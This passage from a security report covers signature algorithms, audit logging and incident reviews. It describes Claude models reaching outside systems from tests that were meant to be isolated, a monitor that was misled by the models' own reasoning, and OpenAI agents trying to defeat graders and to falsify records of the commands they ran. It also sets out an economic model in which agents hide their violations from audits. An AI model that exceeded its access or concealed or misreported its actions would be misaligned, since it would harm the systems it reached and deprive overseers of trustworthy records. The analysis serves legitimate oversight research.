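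The method depends on renewing in time, and the December disclosure makes it harder to judge whether a renewal was in time. The weaknesses have always existed, Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exactly when they found them, and somebody else may have found them earlier. An archive that renews a P-256 timestamp today cannot prove that the signature was still unforgeable yesterday. It should renew anyway, since waiting can only lengthen the period in which someone could have forged the signature. Copies of r that other organisations saved in 2027 would be better evidence, because they don't depend on any signature. The hourly exchange of tree heads between the agency and its two suppliers would produce such copies.

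### Larger signatures and the federal test certificates

The US government is preparing its PKI for the change. In February, the Federal PKI Policy Authority's *Common Policy X.509 Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profiles* (2026) set out draft formats for a parallel test PKI. The test certificates use ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, and the root must use ML-DSA-87, the strongest version. The draft covers smart cards and devices. Its device profile includes software applications, so it could in principle suit a program such as the benefits agent.

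A second draft, the Federal PKI Policy Authority's *Federal Bridge Certification Authority (FBCA) X.509 Certificate and CRL Extensions Profile* (2026), came out in April for organisations that connect through the bridge. Federal bodies must follow it exactly, while companies mostly need only be interoperable. Both drafts are for test certificates only, so an agency can't yet use them to protect payments.

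ML-DSA needs much more space than the algorithms it replaces. The sizes below are in bytes and leave out the formatting around each value.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 64 | 64 |
| P-384 | 96 | 96 |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 384 | 384 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |

With P-384, the public keys and signatures in a program's certificate and its intermediate authority's certificate take up 2 × (96 + 96) = 384 bytes. If the program and the intermediate both used ML-DSA-65 under an ML-DSA-87 root, the total would be (1,952 + 3,309) + (1,952 + 4,627) = 11,840 bytes, about 31 times as much. The extra data would have no noticeable effect on an agent that settles 60 claims an hour, but it might affect a gateway that opens thousands of connections a second.

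If the model company signed each of its ten million daily log records with ML-DSA-65, the signatures would take up 33 gigabytes a day, more than five times as much as the structured records. It would be better to put the records in a Merkle tree and sign the root once a minute. Web browsers are moving to a similar method. Google plans to support Merkle Tree Certificates, in which an authority signs one root for a large batch of certificates and each website shows a proof that its certificate is in the batch. For a batch of a million, that proof would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

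### Designs that limit the damage

The agency can use separate roots for staff, programs, attestation and log signing, with the chip maker holding the attestation root. Someone who stole the log-signing key could not then issue a caseworker's credential. This works only if each service accepts the right root and no other. If the payment service accepted all four for every purpose, and each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, so the agency would be less safe than with a single root. The roots also need separate administrators, because at DigiNotar a shared password removed almost all the benefit of having separate servers.

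Cross-signing protects mainly against outages. Two roots certify the same intermediate authority, so programs can follow the second path if people withdraw trust in the first. But a forger then needs to break only one of the two roots, and neither root helps if the intermediate's own key leaks. For payments above a certain amount, the agency could require valid signatures under both roots. That would make forgery harder, but the failure of either root would stop those payments.

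Threshold keys avoid some of this trade-off. The agency could split a signing key into five shares and let any three holders sign together without assembling the whole key. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least three being compromised would be about 0.12%. Two holders could also lose their shares without stopping the system. But holders who use the same software or cloud account are not independent. Splitting the key also doesn't protect against a broken algorithm, because an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without the shares. The holders can still be tricked into approving a false certificate, so they need to check each request themselves.

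Of these measures, a rehearsed replacement is probably the best use of the agency's budget, because it helps whatever the cause of the failure. Once a year, the agency could install a new root in a test copy of its system, reissue every credential, remove the old root and see what stops working. Removing the old root is the important step, because programs with an unnoticed dependence on it keep working until then. The Dutch government had a weekend to begin replacing its certificates, and Chrome has given the web 102 days, so a rehearsal that takes six months would show that the agency urgently needs a faster process.

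A rehearsal would also identify hardware whose algorithms cannot be changed. Garrett notes that most security chips that hold a computer's identity key support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256 if they are more than a couple of years old. RSA would be slower on them. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. A P-256 key in hardware may therefore still be safer than a stronger key on disk, if breaking P-256 costs more than that. Nobody outside the small group that knows the December findings can say whether it does. Intel's TDX attestation reports also use P-256 signatures, and the agency would have to wait for Intel to change them.

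Public logging of certificates can shorten the time before somebody discovers a forgery, though it does not prevent one. The false Google certificate went unreported for about seven weeks in 2011. Chrome now requires website certificates to come with receipts from public logs, so a similar forgery would either fail in Chrome or appear where Google could find it. The agency might not want to publish the names of its internal programs, but it could send hashes of its certificate log to outside witnesses. It would then have to compare the log with its list of approved programs every day to catch certificates that nobody at the agency requested.

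## Whether the records hold up when something goes wrong

Keeping records and checking them daily takes staff time, so an agency may reasonably ask how useful they are in a real incident. Few organisations publish enough detail to answer that. The table lists three cases where one did, and a federal audit of whether agencies kept the logs they were supposed to keep.

| Case | Layer that failed | Record and its holder | What would have helped most |
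|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of US officials' email, 2023 | Platform (login system) | Mailbox log, held by Microsoft for customers who paid for it | A list of genuine login tokens; longer logs of access to signing keys |
| Copilot logging fault, 2025 | Applications and agents | Audit log with missing entries, held by Microsoft for its customers | A separate record made by the file store |
| Federal logging audit, 2023 | Mostly platform | Incomplete logs, held by each agency | Rules that put the most useful logs first |
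| Claude models' access to outside systems, 2026 | Platform (test environment), then model | Detailed transcripts, held by Anthropic | Routine monitoring of transcripts and network traffic |

### The theft of email from Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, hackers read email at 22 organisations, including the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts.

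Microsoft's email service accepts a signed token from the company's login system instead of asking for a password at every request. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and used it to forge tokens. The email service should have refused that key for organisations' mailboxes, but a flaw in its checks let the tokens through. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys altogether after a manual replacement led to a major outage. It also had no alarm for old keys still in use.

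The State Department noticed first because its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft sold as part of a premium licence. Earlier alerts had been false alarms, but the analysts investigated the new ones and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Detection depended on the log and on the three years' experience of unusual mailbox access that State had used to write its rules. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail.

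Most other victims had no such history to search. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for the Commerce Department, but could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. It first told Commerce that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed that they first gained access on 6 June. British investigators could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity, and spent two days collecting victims' devices because of a wrong theory about stolen tokens. CISA re-enacted the email theft and concluded that the intruders could not have carried it out without creating entries in this log. Those entries were available only to customers with the right licence, which nearly all the victims lacked.

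Microsoft does not know how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses but had no logs that showed the theft. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a copy of a crashed system's memory. It soon realised that it had found no such copy containing the key, but did not correct the explanation until March 2024. Until then, customers believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause.

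Microsoft suspects a link to an earlier intrusion between April and August 2021, 22 to 26 months before State raised the alarm. The 30 months of log retention that M-21-31 required of federal agencies would have covered that period, but the one year in M-26-14 would not. The Board recommends that cloud companies keep logs of access to signing keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It also wants them to keep mailbox logs and other records of access to customers' data, including the provider's own access, for at least six months at no extra charge.

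Shorter token lifetimes would have done little, because whoever holds the signing key can make a new token at any time. The Board also recommends tying tokens to the sender's key, as DPoP does. That would have let the British investigators rule out stolen tokens sooner, but it would not have stopped the forgery, because the group could have tied each false token to a key of its own.

A database of issued tokens is more promising. The login system records each token it issues, and the email service refuses any token not in the database. Google already does this for as many of its tokens as it can. According to the Board, the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins. The benefits agency could use it internally by having its payment service check with the authorisation server that it had issued token 4.

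### Missing entries in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a user's work files. The audit log normally records each file that Copilot opens for a user, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman, the security company's chief technology officer, describes noticing on 4 July 2025 that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without leaving an entry in the log.

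Microsoft fixed the fault in August by changing Copilot, but the fix could not restore the missing log entries. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*, Korman went public after Microsoft said it would not tell customers. A company that had searched its log that spring for signs of an employee reading confidential files might have wrongly cleared the employee, and without a notice it would have had no reason to search again.

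A hash chain cannot reveal events that nobody logged, so it would not have exposed the fault. It would be better for the file store to record every file it releases, whoever requests it, so that customers could compare that log with Copilot's. The two logs would need separate software, since a shared recorder could omit the same event from both. Customers can also have Copilot open a harmless file every day and check that the log records it, though this test might miss an intermittent fault for months.

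Datadog Security Labs found that some administrative changes in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, produced no log entries, even though Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. If the benefits agency had built its agent with such a tool, the investigator might have found no record of a changed setting and wrongly concluded that it had not changed. An assessor should therefore make a change and look for the entry, instead of accepting the supplier's list of logged events.

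### How few federal agencies met the logging deadline

M-21-31 gave US agencies until August 2023 to reach the highest of its logging tiers, which run from 0 to 3. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 23 civilian agencies in *Cybersecurity* (2023). Only three had reached tier 3: the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Three more were at tier 1, and the other 17 were at tier 0, or "not effective".

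The State Department was one of the 17 agencies that GAO found at tier 0, two months after the department had caught an intrusion that Microsoft had missed. The tiers were so strict that they were a poor measure of whether an agency could detect an attack. An agency stayed at tier 0 until all its systems met the basic requirements, and one official said his agency had completed 98% of them. An agency at tier 0 could therefore still have useful logs, but an intruder could probably have found a system in each of the 17 with important logs missing.

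Seventeen agencies blamed a shortage of money or other resources, and 17 said they needed more storage. Twelve mentioned technical problems, such as old systems, and eight mentioned staffing. One estimated it would need more than nine years without extra money for contractors. Another collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have had to collect 70. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year of logs would cost about $511,000 a month instead of $51,000, not counting the further 18 months of storage that the rule required.

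Progress since then is hard to measure. GAO made 19 recommendations for agencies to fully meet the logging rules, and all 19 were still open in May 2026. An open recommendation means the agency has not given GAO enough evidence of compliance, so some agencies may have made considerable progress. That month the White House replaced M-21-31, and GAO has not yet reported on how agencies are doing under the new memorandum.

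M-26-14 drops the all-or-nothing approach. Agencies' plans must focus on continuous monitoring and on finding and investigating threats, Federal News Network (2026) reports. Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) says the memorandum exempts national security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reports that at least one analyst fears the change will do harm.

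The email theft gives some support to the new approach, because one well-chosen log that somebody read was more useful than a high tier. But agencies have to choose the right logs before they know what an intruder will do. Commerce had not chosen this log and could not recover the missing weeks afterwards.

### What Anthropic could reconstruct

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests that should have had no internet access. The assessment does not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests in August. That incident appears in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

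Anthropic had far better records of its incidents than Microsoft had of its stolen key. Its transcripts contained the models' actions, the responses from the systems they reached and the models' written reasoning. For the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, investigators could follow almost 1,900 numbered actions. They could also restart the model from a chosen point, change the evidence it saw and check whether it behaved differently.

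Nobody had read the transcripts closely enough to notice the problem. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It found all three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

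Those three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. If the company had kept or read a random 1% of the runs, there would have been about a 6% chance that the sample included any of the six.

The first search also missed an incident from January because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the incident in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this search found no other cases as severe. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the January evidence would have been gone by August. The episode also supports using outside assessors, since Anthropic found the gap in its own search while preparing for an outside review.

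Anthropic had the transcripts, but its interpretation of them changed. In July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had acted recklessly. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each system response on its own, they judged 79% of the responses to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

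The same statements misled one of Anthropic's monitors. In the company's test on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the written reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed. This gives some support to the design of *Agent Flight Recorder*, which leaves reasoning out of its records. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not described it in its reasoning. It would be better to store the reasoning separately and run the monitor both with and without it.

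Anthropic reports that the blocking monitors it has since built reliably catch this behaviour. A simpler safeguard would be an alarm on any outgoing traffic from a supposedly isolated test, because it would not depend on interpreting what the model wrote. Anthropic held the evidence and assessed its own models, so METR's investigation will be an important check. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

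Reading records on this scale is expensive. The Hugging Face intrusion left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, which investigated the intrusion, spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence and still doubted whether their answers were accurate. An agency with a full log but no budget for reading it would probably learn much less.

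### More audits and better concealment

An agent that expects an audit may follow the rules or hide its violations. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use an economic model to study that choice. They assume the agent understands how its provider will score it. The agent can gain by breaking a rule, and can try to conceal the violation or alter the record. The provider audits at random and sets the penalty in the agent's training objective.

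The usual economic argument is that people obey a rule when the expected penalty is larger than the gain, so a large penalty can make up for rare inspections. This has limits for people, who have only so much to lose and can refuse to take part. A provider can set a much larger penalty for an agent, but the penalty has no effect if the evidence disappears.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how that happens. Suppose the penalty is 100 points, and an agent can spend 2 points to destroy all the evidence. Its results are then:

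open violation = gain − audit rate × 100

hidden violation = gain − 2

| | 1% of runs audited | 10% of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would gain 1.5 points | Breaks the rule openly (result: 0.5) | Obeys the rule |
| Agent that would gain 5 points | Breaks the rule openly (result: 4) | Breaks the rule and hides it (result: 3) |

More frequent audits stop the first agent but give the second a reason to hide its violations. The auditor would then find no violations and might conclude that both agents were complying. A larger penalty would not change the second agent's behavior, because nobody could impose it. But if the evidence survived concealment 20% of the time, a penalty of 200 points would lower the expected result of a hidden violation to 5 − 2 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 200) = −1, and the second agent would comply too.

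Gans and Holden find that even rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives and agents cannot learn in advance which runs the provider will audit. If agents can erase the evidence, the provider has to make concealment harder or reduce what agents gain from a violation, for example by giving them credit for stopping.

The benefits agency could apply this by sending each log entry to a store that the agent cannot alter, with copies at another organisation. Without copies, a tamper-evident log would show only that an entry was missing. If the agency treated every unexplained gap as a violation, it would sometimes penalise an agent that had done nothing wrong, because ordinary crashes and overloads also cause gaps.

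Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured rate of misconduct. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the prediction fairly well. According to Gans and Holden, OpenAI's agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader did not check this. Some developed ways to make a record of commands show different actions from those they had taken. Anthropic, by contrast, found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

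Anthropic's experiments also raise doubts about how consistently agents weigh gains against penalties. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits came just before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. If the agent were making a stable calculation, the reminder's effect would presumably not fade so quickly.

Some indirect evidence supports the suggestion to give credit for stopping. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible ones that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released version. The test did not measure concealment.

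### Incidents that leave no record

Published cases make logging look better than it is, because an incident that leaves no record is much less likely to be published. Suppose that half of 1,000 incidents leave good records, and that investigators discover 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. They would discover 400 incidents with good records and 25 without, so 94% of the known cases would have good records, compared with 50% of all incidents.

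The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, notes that no specific harmful event has been described. This is weak evidence that the Copilot fault caused no harm, because if someone had read a company's files through Copilot, the company would have lacked the log entries that could reveal it.

Case reports also cannot establish that a different safeguard would have prevented the harm. A database of issued tokens would have blocked Storm-0558's forged ones, but the group might have found another way in. The group turned to phishing almost immediately after Microsoft cancelled the stolen key.

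An organisation can get a better estimate of its own gaps by creating events on purpose and checking whether the logs record them. At the benefits agency, staff who do not run the logs could carry out 300 harmless actions, chosen at random from a list covering all seven layers. If the logs recorded all 300, the agency could be about 95% confident that they missed fewer than 1% of such actions. That figure would apply only to the kinds of action on the list, and an intruder may well do something the list leaves out.
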